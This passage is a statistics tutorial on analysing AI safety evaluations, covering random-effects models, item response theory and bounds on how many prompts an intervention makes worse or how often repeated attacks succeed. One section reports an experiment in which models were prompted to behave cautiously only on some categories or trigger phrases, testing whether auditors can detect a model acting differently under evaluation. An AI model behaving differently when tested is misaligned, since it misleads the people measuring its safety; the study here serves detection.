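For a balanced test with nothing else varying between runs, the mean paired difference and its interval are enough. A fixed-effects model is more useful when the runs are unbalanced, which can happen when some runs fail with errors or when the evaluator reuses old baseline runs, as in the example where pooling gave −39.7 points. Equal-weighted paired differences also handle imbalance, but they become very noisy if many prompts have only one or two runs in an arm.

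A fixed-effects model is most useful when a condition other than the intervention varies from run to run. If most baseline runs used temperature 0 and most intervention runs used temperature 1, the paired differences would mix the effect of the intervention with that of temperature. The model can include temperature as a covariate and separate the two effects, provided that enough prompts ran at both temperatures in at least one arm. If every baseline run used one temperature and every intervention run used the other, no model could separate them. The same applies to a change of judge or an update to the provider's service halfway through the test.

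A characteristic that never varies within a prompt, such as its topic, cancels along with the constant. Breslow and Day explain that its interaction with the arm remains in the model, so the evaluator can still estimate how the odds ratio differs between topics. *Analysis of odds, probability, and hazard ratios* (2019) describes Mantel-Haenszel methods for such models, in which the log odds ratio depends on known characteristics of each group.

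The logit version is also the right model for relative effects, such as a claim that a safeguard reduces the odds of failure by a similar factor on chemistry and hacking prompts even though their baseline failure rates are very different. For such a claim, the evaluator should use conditional logistic regression or Mantel-Haenszel, never a model that estimates 300 separate constants, and should report the average effect in percentage points along with the odds ratio.

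## Should the baselines be modelled as draws from a distribution?

A random-effects model treats the prompts' baselines as draws from a distribution with an assumed shape, usually a bell curve. It estimates the distribution's centre and spread instead of a separate constant for each of the 300 prompts, which avoids the bias that comes from estimating so many constants. It also uses the prompts that always or never fail, which conditional logistic regression leaves out.

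The most common version has the same equation as the fixed-effects logit, plus an assumption about the constants:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × arm, where a ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, across prompts, of the log-odds of failure at baseline. The software estimates μ, σ and b by finding the values that make the scores most probable, averaging over the possible values of each prompt's a. This is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). A fuller version also gives each prompt its own b, drawn from a second normal distribution with standard deviation τ.

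### Shrinkage

Suppose a prompt has no failures in five baseline runs. If many other prompts in the set fail often, this result is probably partly luck, so a random-effects model moves the estimate from 0% towards the average. On the log-odds scale this takes software, but a version on the probability scale is simple:

estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average rate, where w = V0/(V0 + W0/K).

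In the invented data, the between-prompt variance V0 is 0.060 and the within-prompt variance W0 is 0.190, so w is 0.61 with five runs. An observed rate of 0% becomes 19%, and 60% becomes 56%. This is equivalent to adding 3.2 imaginary runs to each prompt at the average failure rate. The prompts with no failures in five runs have an average true failure rate of 22.7%, so 19% is a much better estimate than 0%. With 20 runs, w rises to 0.86 and the estimate moves less from the observed rate.

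Shrinkage improves the estimates on average, but it can mislead on an unusual prompt. If one prompt always fails in a set where the others rarely do, its estimated failure rate will be too low, and it may be the prompt the evaluator most needs to know about.

### From log-odds to percentage points

To get the average effect in percentage points, the software calculates the fall in the failure rate at each possible value of a and averages over the fitted curve:

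average effect = mean of [1/(1 + e^−(a + b)) − 1/(1 + e^−a)].

A common mistake is to calculate the fall in failure rate only for a prompt with the average log-odds. In the invented data, that prompt's failure rate falls from 50% to 20%, or 30.0 points. Averaging over a normal curve with the correct mean (0) and standard deviation (1.13) gives a fall of 25.3 points. The true figure is 24.7 points, and the 0.6-point difference arises because the log-odds in the data form three clumps instead of a normal curve. If the target is the average for the tested prompts, the evaluator averages over the estimates for those 300 prompts instead of over the curve.

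### Why effects need their own distribution

Leaving the prompt-specific effect out of the model means assuming that the intervention changes every prompt's odds by the same factor. If the effects vary across prompts, the interval for new prompts is too narrow.

For the invented filter that works on only half the prompts, a linear model with only a random intercept gives the same standard error as the fixed-effects default, and that standard error is too small. With five runs per arm, a 95% interval would cover the true effect only 81% of the time. With 50 runs, the model gives a standard error of 0.47 points instead of the correct 1.81. More runs make the problem worse because the model assumes the effect is the same on every prompt, so its standard error keeps shrinking as runs are added. When effects vary, the number of prompts limits how precisely the average effect can be estimated,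 and that number stays at 300.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found the same problem in real data. Statistical models with only random intercepts could lead to overly optimistic conclusions, because a grader could be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes terms for this kind of variation in a GLMM of 29,923 results from 54 language models on 1,117 tasks. One term accounts for a language model doing better on some benchmarks than its overall level would suggest, which can change the rankings even if the averages stay the same.

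Estimating τ requires repeated runs. With one run per arm, each prompt has one of four outcomes, so the data amount to three independent proportions. The intercept-only model already needs all three to estimate μ, σ and b, leaving none for τ.

### Narrower intervals at NIST

Keller and colleagues fitted GLMMs to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). On GPQA-Diamond, three ways of estimating each model's accuracy on new questions gave similar estimates but different intervals. The intervals were widest for the simple average with its textbook standard error, narrower after averaging repeated runs of each question, and narrowest for the GLMM. NIST claims this advantage only for a GLMM that is "well specified", meaning that its assumptions roughly hold.

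A GLMM may offer less benefit in a paired safety test, since subtracting one arm from the other already removes most of the differences between prompts. But it also shows where the variance comes from. Language models averaged about 83% accuracy on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on word problems about tables and one on logical fallacies. Accuracy varied more between questions on the table task, while on the fallacies task the models were less consistent when asked the same question again. An evaluator planning a new test would want more prompts if it resembled the table task and more runs per prompt if it resembled the fallacies task.

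The question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models. If the same is true of safety prompts, human severity labels will be a poor substitute for measured baselines.

### HiBayES and very small data sets

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published software for the Bayesian version of these models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) say in *HiBayES* that the software gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because shrinkage lets related tests share information. This would be valuable for evaluating agents, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

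Their examples don't establish this. The first has 1,257 coding results and 6,768 reasoning results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Its prior for the spread between the two domains is concentrated below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although the domains turned out to be about 1.8 apart. Thousands of results can outweigh that prior. With 20 results per domain, a rough calculation suggests that the prior would almost erase the 37-point gap, making the estimates stable but badly wrong.

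Luettgau and colleagues also report that their intervals are wider than conventional error bars, which seems to contradict NIST, but they compare their 95% intervals with error bars of a single standard error. For the coding result, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs runs from 44% to 49%.

One rule treats two language models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsuitable for a safety comparison, because a very small test can produce an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. An evaluator should instead calculate the interval for the difference between the arms, which also preserves the pairing.

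### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, uses a closely related model. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. The log-odds of a correct answer are discrimination × (ability − difficulty).

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats language models as test-takers and safe responses as correct answers. The study, whose senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, covers eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, with one response per prompt at temperature 0. Its main distribution describes the models' abilities. The prompt parameters also have priors, which keep their estimates stable.

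In this framework, an intervention that raises a language model's ability changes each prompt's odds by a factor that depends on the prompt's discrimination. A common odds ratio requires all discriminations to be equal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equality on all eight. BIC, which penalizes extra parameters heavily, still favored equal discriminations on seven. The data compare different language models instead of one model with and without an intervention, but they are a good reason to doubt a common odds ratio.

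One ability explained only 47% of the variance between language models across the benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless ones (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A test set with both kinds of prompts therefore needs a separate intervention effect for each kind.

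Harmful prompts may need to be divided further. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed the results of 81 language models on HarmBench. They predicted unseen results better with three abilities per language model, for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests, than with one. The prediction error (log-loss) was 0.258 with three abilities and 0.322 for the best statistical model with one.

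Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran one experiment that resembles a test of a safety intervention. They used system prompts that told language models to be as cautious as possible, to see whether an auditor could detect a model behaving differently under evaluation. When the instruction applied to all 196 of the experiment's HarmBench prompts, estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 on the log-odds scale. When it applied only to one category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase, the rise was 0.24 to 0.35.

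One statistic measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is, given its ability. It flagged 90% of the runs restricted to one category, 97% of those with a trigger and 35% of the uniform runs, with a false-positive rate of 10%. An evaluator could use it to spot an intervention that affects some prompts much more than others.

### Do refusal baselines fit a normal curve?

Safety results often cluster near 0% or 100%. Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four refusal tests in the HELM Safety collection had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, with almost every language model passing almost every prompt. A normal distribution on the log-odds scale would need a standard deviation of roughly 11, about ten times the spread in the invented data, to reproduce how rarely Gemma's label changed between runs in Larsen's data. A prompt just one standard deviation above even odds would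 then get a refusal 99.998% of the time.

The normal curve also cannot include a prompt that never fails, because its log-odds of failure would be minus infinity. Such a prompt gets a small positive failure probability instead. A few runs are not enough to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, so the estimate depends on the assumed curve.

This matters most when failures are rare. In the earlier example with 300 prompts and no failures in five runs each, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate for new prompts was 0.99% without any assumption about the baselines. Suppose the evaluator instead assumes that the baselines follow a beta distribution, which can concentrate near 0 and 1. The more spread out the rates are, the fewer imaginary runs shrinkage adds to each prompt. The limit is 0.83% with 0.1 imaginary runs, 0.44% with one and 0.24% with ten. The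 evaluator cannot tell from the data which spread is right, because a beta distribution with any of these spreads fits perfectly as its average approaches zero, so the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption.

*The impact of a misspecified random-effects distribution* (Litière, Alonso and Molenberghs, 2008) shows that assuming the wrong shape can bias estimates from more informative data. Litière and colleagues simulated binary outcomes with nine true distributions for the intercepts, then fitted a model that assumed a normal one. The estimate of σ² was badly biased in most settings. Once the true variance reached 16, effects of characteristics that vary only between subjects were biased by 20% or more in some cases. Real data can produce estimated variances that large. In the schizophrenia trial that prompted the study, the estimate was above 20, and 75% of the control patients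 had the same outcome at every visit.

### Checking the shape

An evaluator can simulate new data sets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one, which Bayesians call a posterior predictive check. For safety tests, it is useful to compare the number of prompts in each arm with no failures or only failures. If the real data have many more of these prompts than the simulated data, the fitted distribution is a poor match at the extremes.

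Passing the check is weak evidence that the shape is right. For the invented data, a normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation predicts that about 33 prompts will have no failures in five baseline runs, and the three clumps predict about 36. Chance alone typically moves the count by five or six, so the check cannot distinguish three clumps from a smooth curve here.

The evaluator can also refit the model with other distribution shapes. Luettgau and colleagues did this for GAIA, a test of AI agents on which most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. A model with beta-distributed success rates fitted better than one with only normally distributed task effects. But the better-fitting model also let success rates vary separately for each combination of task, language model and reasoning effort, so the improvement may reflect task-specific effects as much as the distribution's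 shape.

Litière and colleagues recommend trying several shapes for the distribution, including mixtures of normal curves, which can have more than one peak. If the results barely change, the evaluator can be fairly confident in them. However, even the mixtures were not fully robust in Litière and colleagues' simulations, so agreement between shapes doesn't prove that any of them is correct.

### The defence

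McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, argue that critics exaggerate the harm done by assuming the wrong shape for the distribution. They say that the wrong shape mostly distorts quantities researchers seldom need, and that many of the alarming simulations use extreme cases. The assumed shape has little influence on the estimated effect of something that varies within each subject. A safety intervention varies within each prompt, because every prompt runs both with and without it.

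With one run per arm, a random-intercept model gives the same odds ratio as conditional logistic regression, even if the assumed shape of the baseline distribution is wrong. Consistent with this, Litière and colleagues found that the bias in their within-subject effect stayed below 5% in every random-intercept scenario. McCulloch and Neuhaus fitted models with four very different distribution shapes to blood-pressure data from a trial of 2,763 women, and the estimated effects were very similar.

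This is a strong defence of the estimated odds ratio, but most of the evidence concerns models with only a random intercept, which make the interval for new prompts too narrow when effects vary between prompts. Adding a prompt-specific effect fixes that but requires assuming a second distribution, and Litière and colleagues found that assuming the wrong shape did more harm with two random effects. One solution is to keep the simpler model for the estimate and get the interval by resampling whole prompts and refitting the model each time.

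Luettgau and colleagues instead defend priors by arguing that stating a prior explicitly lets others criticise it, and that evaluators usually know too much about a test to consider every success rate equally likely. They recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, to see whether the results are plausible. That check might well have revealed the narrow prior in their first example.

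### Fixed or random effects?

The two approaches can give different estimates when the runs are unbalanced. In the earlier example with extra baseline runs, the true average effect is −24.7 points. The fixed-effects model estimates −25.6, and a linear random-effects model estimates about −28. The random-effects model assumes that a prompt's baseline is unrelated to how its runs are divided between the arms, so it partly compares runs from different prompts. Adding each prompt's share of intervention runs as a covariate brings the estimate back to −25.6.

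In a balanced test with many prompts, modelling the baselines as draws from a distribution hardly changes the estimated average effect. An evaluator also doesn't need random effects to estimate the average effect on new prompts, because the paired differences give an interval for it without any assumption about the distribution's shape. Both methods require the tested prompts to be a fair sample.

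The main disagreement is whether greater precision and more detailed statements about new prompts justify assuming a distribution that nobody can fully verify. For example, a random-effects model can estimate the chance that the next harmful request will succeed more than 10% of the time, which neither the average effect nor a common odds ratio can provide. Users of fixed-effects models would rather leave such a question unanswered than rely on an assumed distribution to answer it.

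With 300 prompts and five runs per arm, there is little reason to assume a distribution for the baselines when estimating the average effect. The assumption is easier to justify for an agent test with ten expensive tasks, where intervals without it may be too wide to guide a decision. Even then, the evaluator should report the result under at least two plausible distribution shapes, and include prompt-specific effects if there are enough runs to estimate them.

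## What can a few runs per prompt not reveal?

If an evaluator runs each prompt only a few times and assumes nothing about how baseline failure rates are distributed, the data can't determine a single answer to some questions about an intervention. Even with unlimited prompts, the data only confine the answer to a range, which can be very narrow or so wide that it is almost useless.

The economist Charles Manski developed the study of such ranges, called partial identification, from the late 1980s onwards. He worked out the range that unlimited data of the kind collected would leave under as few assumptions as possible, then added assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrowed it. Before then, researchers who couldn't estimate a quantity had usually added assumptions until they got a single number. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but less believable conclusions, which Manski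 called the law of decreasing credibility.

### What K runs measure

Suppose every prompt runs twice at baseline. The evaluator can count how many prompts fail zero times, once and twice. If the runs are conditionally independent (a later section drops this assumption), the expected shares are

no failures: the average of (1 − p0)²

one failure: the average of 2p0(1 − p0)

two failures: the average of p0².

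In the invented data these are 31%, 38% and 31%. The average of p0 is the last share plus half of the middle one, which is 50%, and the average of p0² is the last share, 31%. Because the three shares add up to 100%, they provide only two independent numbers, and the evaluator has used both to calculate these averages.

In general, K runs per prompt give the first K moments of the baselines' distribution, which are the averages of p0, p0² and so on up to p0 to the power K. Two populations of prompts with the same first K moments produce the same data. For example, in another population, 19.4% of the prompts might always fail and 80.6% might fail 38% of the time. Two runs per prompt would again give shares of 31%, 38% and 31%, so adding prompts could not distinguish this population from the invented one.

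If each prompt runs K times in both arms, the data also identify averages across prompts of products such as p0 × p1, with each factor raised to a power of up to K. The average effect depends only on the averages of p0 and p1, so one run per prompt in each arm is enough to identify it. Answering the three questions below requires more than those two averages.

### How many prompts got worse?

An evaluator may want to know whether a safeguard that helps on average has made some prompts more likely to fail. With one run per arm, counting the prompts that passed at baseline and failed with the safeguard does not answer this, because a prompt can do both by chance. In the invented data, no prompt became more likely to fail, but the count would still include about 25 of the 300 prompts (8.2%).

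The 8.2% isn't an upper limit either. The failure rate falls by 24.7 percentage points on average, and no single prompt can improve by more than 100 points, so at least 24.7% of the prompts must have improved. The other 75.3% could all have got worse. Here is a population in which they do:

- 24.7% of the prompts always fail at baseline and never fail with the intervention.
- 37.5% fail about 67% of the time in both arms, and very slightly more often with the intervention.
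- 37.8% almost never fail in either arm, but again very slightly more often with the intervention.

With one run per arm, this population gives almost the same results as the invented data, including the 8.2%. The share of prompts that got worse could therefore be anything from zero to about 75%. Counting only prompts that got worse by at least 10 points lowers the upper limit only to 68%.

A second run in each arm makes a remarkable difference in this example. For each prompt, define

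g = p1(1 − p0) − 0.25 × p0(1 − p1).

The quantity g is zero whenever a prompt's odds ratio is 0.25. Because g² contains no power of p0 or p1 above the second, two runs per arm are enough to determine its average. In the invented data that average is zero, and since squares can't be negative, g must be zero for every prompt. With unlimited prompts, the evaluator would therefore know that every prompt either has an odds ratio of 0.25 or has the same result in every run of both arms, so none could have got worse.

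This argument requires the odds ratio to be exactly constant, as it is in the invented data but won't be in real data. Also, 300 prompts give only a rough estimate of the average of g². A prompt whose failure rate rises from 0% to 10% adds 0.01 to the sum of the squares, so a few such prompts would be hard to notice. The invented filter that works on half of the prompts leaves the other half unchanged, and no number of runs can distinguish an unchanged prompt from one that got infinitesimally worse. It is therefore better to ask how many prompts got worse by at least, say, 10 points.

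### If each arm uses different prompts

Some tests use separate prompts for each arm, as a medical trial uses separate patients. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies how many people an intervention harms when each person gets only one version of it. For example, suppose half of the users shown a website's old design click a button, and half of those shown the new design do too. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have made everyone who would have clicked stop and everyone else start.

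Kallus treats each person's outcome under each version as fixed, so a person is harmed if the outcome would be good under the old version and bad under the new one. The corresponding share of prompts is the 8.2% that pass at baseline and fail with the intervention. A crossed test, which runs every prompt in both arms, measures this share directly. If the arms use separate prompts, the evaluator knows only that 50.0% of runs fail at baseline and 25.3% fail with the intervention. The share that goes from a pass to a failure can't exceed the 50.0% that pass at baseline or the 25.3% that fail with the intervention. It must also be at least as large as any rise in the average failure rate, but here the rate fell, so the lower limit is zero. These limits of 0% and 25.3% are known as Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Kallus proves that no narrower range is possible without further information.

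Knowing more about each prompt narrows the range, because the evaluator can compute the bounds within each category and average them. If the three hidden groups were labeled, the upper limits would be 5.9%, 20% and 20%, which average 15.3%. Kallus shows that the data determine the share exactly only if, within each category, at least one arm always has the same outcome.

These bounds are often wide because they allow for extreme cases. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, narrow them by assuming something about r, the correlation between the two outcomes of the same person. Let a be the share that passes at baseline and b the share that fails with the intervention. Translated into the terms used here, their formula is

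share going from pass to failure = ab − r × √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

If r is zero, this is 0.5 × 0.253, or 12.6%. A positive correlation lowers it, so an evaluator who assumes only that r isn't negative can cut the upper limit from 25.3% to 12.6%. Assuming also that r is at most 0.5 raises the lower limit from zero to 1.8%. Wu and colleagues point out that a lower limit above zero can seem paradoxical, because it means some people must be harmed even though the intervention helps on average. The true correlation in the invented data is 0.20, which gives the correct 8.2%.

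In medicine, a positive correlation between outcomes with and without treatment can be considered a mild assumption, because a patient in poor health tends to do badly either way. The assumption is also plausible for a set of harmful prompts, since a request that is hard for the model to refuse will probably remain so. It is much less plausible for a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, because a more cautious model may fail less often on the harmful prompts and more often on the harmless ones, which could make the correlation negative. An evaluator should make the assumption separately for each kind of prompt, if at all.

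If each arm uses separate prompts, even unlimited runs wouldn't show how many prompts got worse. The evaluator would learn that a third of the prompts fail 20% of the time at baseline and that a third fail 50% of the time with the intervention, but not whether these are the same prompts, so up to a third could have got worse. In a crossed test, where every prompt is run in both arms, two runs per arm were enough to rule this out.

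### The risk from repeated attempts

An attacker can send the same harmful request many times, so an evaluator may want to know how often at least one of ten attempts would succeed with the intervention in place. For one prompt, the chance is 1 − (1 − p1)^10. The average over the invented prompts is 78.2%.

With only one run per prompt, the evaluator knows that the average failure rate is 25.3%. If every prompt had this rate, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.747^10, or 94.6%. An evaluator who applies the formula to the average rate gets this figure, which is the highest possible. Extra attempts add less and less to the risk on a given prompt, so for a fixed average rate the risk is greatest when all prompts are equally vulnerable. At the other extreme, 25.3% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. Repeating an attempt then never changes the outcome,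 so the chance stays at 25.3%.

A second run adds the average of p1², which is 0.098, and rules out both extremes. For a curve like this one, the populations that match both averages and give the lowest and highest risk each have just two kinds of prompts, one of which never fails or always fails. The risk is lowest, at 64.9%, if 34.6% of the prompts never fail and the others fail 38.7% of the time. It is highest, at 90.8%, if 5.7% always fail and the others fail 20.8% of the time.

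The same method works for more runs. The table's last column gives the share of prompts that could be perfectly safe with the intervention.

| Runs per prompt | At least one failure in ten attempts | Prompts that never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% to 94.6% | 0% to 74.7% |
| 2 | 64.9% to 90.8% | 0% to 34.6% |
| 3 | 69.3% to 79.6% | 0% to 29.7% |
| 5 | 78.0% to 78.2% | 0% to 9.9% |
| True value | 78.2% | 0% |

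Five runs per prompt nearly answer the question about ten attempts, but they leave much uncertainty about how many prompts are perfectly safe. With five runs, about 110 of the 300 prompts would show no failures under the intervention. The moments show that at most about 30 of them could be perfectly safe, and in fact none are.

This uncertainty affects the estimated risk when an attacker makes more attempts. For 100 attempts, the true risk is 99.9%, but five runs per prompt can only narrow it to between 90.1% and 99.9%. After so many attempts, almost every prompt that can fail will have failed at least once, so the risk depends mainly on how many prompts can never fail.

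The ranges in the table apply to an unlimited number of prompts. With 300 prompts, sampling error makes them wider, especially the ranges that depend on the fourth and fifth moments. The evaluator can avoid the extrapolation by running some prompts ten times each. The chance of at least one failure in ten attempts can then be estimated as the share of those prompts that failed at least once.

### Prompts that ran only at baseline

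Suppose a team has baseline results for some prompts but never ran them with the intervention. From other prompts, it knows that the intervention multiplies the odds of failure by 0.25, and it is willing to assume that this applies here too. A prompt's failure probability would then change to

p1 = p0/(4 − 3p0).

If the untested prompts have the same mix of baselines as the invented data, the correct average failure rate with the intervention is 25.3%. With one baseline run per prompt, the team knows only that the average p0 is 50%. If every prompt had a p0 of 50%, the intervention would lower the average to 20%. If half of the prompts always failed and the other half never did, an odds ratio of 0.25 would change nothing and the average would stay at 50%. The team can therefore only place the average between 20% and 50%, even though it knows the odds ratio exactly.

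Two runs narrow this to between 23.4% and 30.1%. The upper end comes from the population described earlier, in which 19.4% of prompts always fail and the others fail 38% of the time. With three runs the range is 25.0% to 27.2%, and with five it is 25.3% to 25.4%.

Davezies and colleagues give a general method for such problems that needs no search over possible populations. The case of one run shows how it works. Give each prompt a weight of 1 − 0.75p0, which averages 0.625. The weighted average of p1 is known to be 0.2, because p1 times the weight is just p0/4. Some algebra then gives

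average of p1 = 0.625 × (0.2 + 3M),

where M is the weighted average of p1². One run doesn't determine M, but M can't be less than the square of the weighted average, 0.04, or more than the weighted average itself, 0.2. Substituting these limits gives 20% and 50%.

With K runs, a similar set of weights gives the first K moments, and the answer depends on only one unknown number, moment K + 1. Simple formulas give its lowest and highest possible values, which are never more than 1/4^K apart. That is at most 0.25 with one run, 0.063 with two and 0.001 with five. Other factors multiply this gap, but Davezies and colleagues show that the final range shrinks quickly with more runs if the odds differ between conditions by less than a factor of five. An odds ratio of 0.25 is a factor of four, so it qualifies. For a factor of five or more, the range may still shrink quickly, but their result doesn't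 guarantee it.

In one simulated example, the units' log-odds follow a bell curve, and the goal is to estimate how fast the probability changes with a continuous variable. The true value is 0.2067. Two observations per unit narrow it to between 0.2006 and 0.2124, and a third narrows it to between 0.2059 and 0.2069, reducing the width of the range from about 0.012 to 0.001.

Davezies and colleagues prove that the range shrinks to a single point when the number of kinds of units is at most half the number of observations per unit. The invented data have three kinds of baseline, so six runs per prompt would determine the answer exactly. Real prompts are unlikely to fall into three exact groups, but a range can be very narrow even when they don't.

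The ends of the range can be difficult to estimate when conditions vary a lot between runs. Davezies and colleagues offer a shortcut, which replaces the unknown moment with the best approximation from the known ones and then widens the interval by the largest possible error. With two baseline runs, the shortcut puts the average at 22.5%, with an error of at most 11.9 points. That gives a range of 10.6% to 34.4%, much wider than the exact range of 23.4% to 30.1%. But in their simulations, the approximation error was tiny compared with the sampling error. With 1,000 units and two observations each, the shortcut's 95% interval in the bell-curve example was slightly narrower on average than the one based on the exact range (0.210 against 0.221), and it covered the true value 97% of the time.

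### A simpler way to compute a range

Pakel and Weidner propose another method in a paper last revised in September 2026. Their method gives each prompt a low score and a high score based on its results. For every possible failure probability, the expected low score must be no higher than the quantity of interest, and the expected high score must be no lower. If this holds for every prompt, the averages of the two expected scores lie on either side of the true average, however the baselines are distributed.

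For the prompts with one baseline run, the low score could be 0.52 for a failure and −0.12 for a pass. Its expected value, −0.12 + 0.64p0, is a line that touches the curve p0/(4 − 3p0) at p0 = 0.5 and lies below it everywhere else. The high score could be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Its expected value is p0, which is never below the curve. Half of the prompts fail, so the low score averages 20% and the high score averages 50%, the same range as before.

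The match is exact here because the line touches the curve at the true average baseline. If the average were 30%, the same scores would give a lower limit of 7.2%, while the best possible limit is 9.7%. Pakel and Weidner call their limits outer bounds because they contain the narrowest possible range but may be somewhat wider. In practice, the scores can be computed by linear programming, and Pakel and Weidner recommend minimizing the largest expected gap between the two scores. Here that would give a lower limit of 16.7%, the same as assuming that every prompt's failure rate could fall by 33.3 points, the most that an odds ratio of 0.25 allows.

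The wider outer bounds are more reliable when there are many possible conditions. In one of the paper's simulations, 200 units had two observations each, and a variable that affected the outcome could take six values in one version and 12 in another. Finding the narrowest range required estimating the outcome probabilities separately for every combination of values. This worked with six values, but with 12 the estimated range missed the true effect almost every time. The outer bounds worked in both cases. A safety test in which every run uses the same settings doesn't have this problem, but one that varies the temperature, language and judge might.

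The outer bounds also lost little precision in the other simulations. With a common effect and five observations per unit, they were almost identical to the narrowest possible range, and both were close to a single point for most of the effect sizes tested.

### When each prompt has its own effect

These narrow ranges depend heavily on assuming a common odds ratio. In Pakel and Weidner's simulations of a model where each unit has its own effect as well as its own baseline, the range no longer shrank to a point, even with ten observations per unit. With few observations and an average effect near zero, the range didn't show whether the effect was positive or negative.

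Pakel and Weidner find a similar contrast in real data when they estimate how having a child under three affects whether married American women are in the labour force. With a separate effect for each woman, data on 929 women over seven surveys put the average effect between −24.5 and −6.7 percentage points. With a common effect and two other variables in the model, data on 993 women over five surveys put it between −10.1 and −9.8 points. The first range is 17.8 points wide and the second is 0.3, even though the first draws on more surveys, but the comparison isn't exact because the samples and variables differ. Seven conventional models, all of which assume a common effect, gave single estimates of −12.2 to −15.9 points on the first data set. Pakel and Weidner describe the wider range as a "reality check" on such estimates.

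The effect is even less certain for prompts that ran in only one arm. If the intervention could have any effect on each prompt, baseline runs give no information about what it would do. Pakel and Weidner describe a simple bound from earlier work that sets the missing arm's failure rate first to 0% and then to 100%. The width of the resulting range for the average effect, in percentage points, equals the percentage of prompts that ran in only one arm.

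Suppose 60 of the 300 invented prompts, 20 from each group, ran only at baseline. Without any assumption about the effects, the average effect on all 300 prompts lies between −29.8 and −9.8 points. With two baseline runs per prompt and a known odds ratio of 0.25, it lies between −25.1 and −23.8, but almost all of this precision comes from assuming the odds ratio.

The odds ratio itself may not be identified if earlier results determine which arm a prompt runs in. Evaluators sometimes save money by running the intervention only on prompts that failed at baseline. They then never see a prompt pass at baseline and fail with the intervention, and conditional logistic regression relies on comparing such prompts with those that do the reverse. *Identification in a Binary Choice Panel Data Model with a Predetermined Covariate* (Bonhomme, Dano and Graham, 2023) shows that when earlier outcomes can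 influence the later arm in any way, the common effect in a logit model is never point-identified, however many observations each unit has.

In Bonhomme and colleagues' numerical examples, the identified range was still informative and narrowed quickly with more observations, though they warn that the range could be wider in other examples. They also note that restricting how outcomes influence the later arm may help. An evaluator can avoid the problem entirely by deciding in advance which prompts run in which arm.

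### Confidence intervals around a range

A range such as 20% to 50% is what unlimited prompts would give. With a limited number, both ends are estimates, so the confidence interval has to extend beyond them.

Pakel and Weidner's scores make this easy because each end is a simple average. Suppose 300 prompts have one baseline run each, and half of the runs fail. The low scores have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the lower end has a standard error of 0.32/√300, or 1.8 points. The standard error of the upper end is 2.9 points. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 16.4% to 55.7%.

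This interval is slightly wider than necessary if the aim is to cover the true value rather than the whole range. The true value can't be near both ends of a wide range at once, so only one end is likely to cause a miss. Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 how to adjust for this, and Davezies and colleagues use their method. The multiplier is 1.96 when the range is a single point and falls towards 1.645 as the range becomes wide compared with the sampling error. In the example, the interval becomes 17.0% to 54.7%. The adjustment made only a moderate difference in Pakel and Weidner's simulations.

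More prompts would shrink either interval towards the estimated range of 20% to 50%, but no further. An evaluator should therefore report both the range and the interval around it, because readers who see only the interval can't tell whether more prompts or more runs per prompt would help. Here, even a million prompts would trim only a few points from each end of the interval, while a second run per prompt would narrow the range from 30 points to 7.

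The odds ratio is usually an estimate too. Pakel and Weidner's simplest solution is to compute the interval for every value in the odds ratio's confidence interval, then take the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. With five runs per arm on the 300 invented prompts, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was about 0.21 to 0.30. For prompts with two baseline runs, this widens the range from 23.4%–30.1% to 20.6%–31.9%, before allowing for sampling error in the baseline runs. To get 95% coverage overall, the evaluator can again use a 97.5% interval for each source of error. Their second method requires the scores to be valid at both ends of the odds ratio's interval, which avoids repeating the calculation many times. Intervals from both methods tend to cover the true value more than 95% of the time.

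### Which assumptions are believable?

Assuming a common odds ratio means assuming that every prompt's failure rate moves in the same direction, so an odds ratio below 1 implies that no prompt was made worse. This comes close to assuming the answer, and the differences between prompts that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured are a good reason to doubt it. The assumption is more credible for a narrow set of similar prompts, and an evaluator can test it with two or more runs per arm. With one run per arm, it is better to say that the number of prompts made worse is unknown.

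To predict failures over repeated attempts, an evaluator could assume that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. Fitted to the first two moments of the invented data, this distribution predicts a 79.1% chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, close to the true 78.2%. The assumption narrows a 26-point range to a single number, which happens to be nearly right. But two runs can't test the assumption, since some beta distribution matches any possible pair of moments. A third run would barely help in this case, because the fitted distribution predicts that 4.7% of the prompts fail all three runs and the true share is 4.4%, a difference of about one prompt in 300. Unless each run is very expensive, running some of the prompts ten times is more convincing than assuming a distribution.

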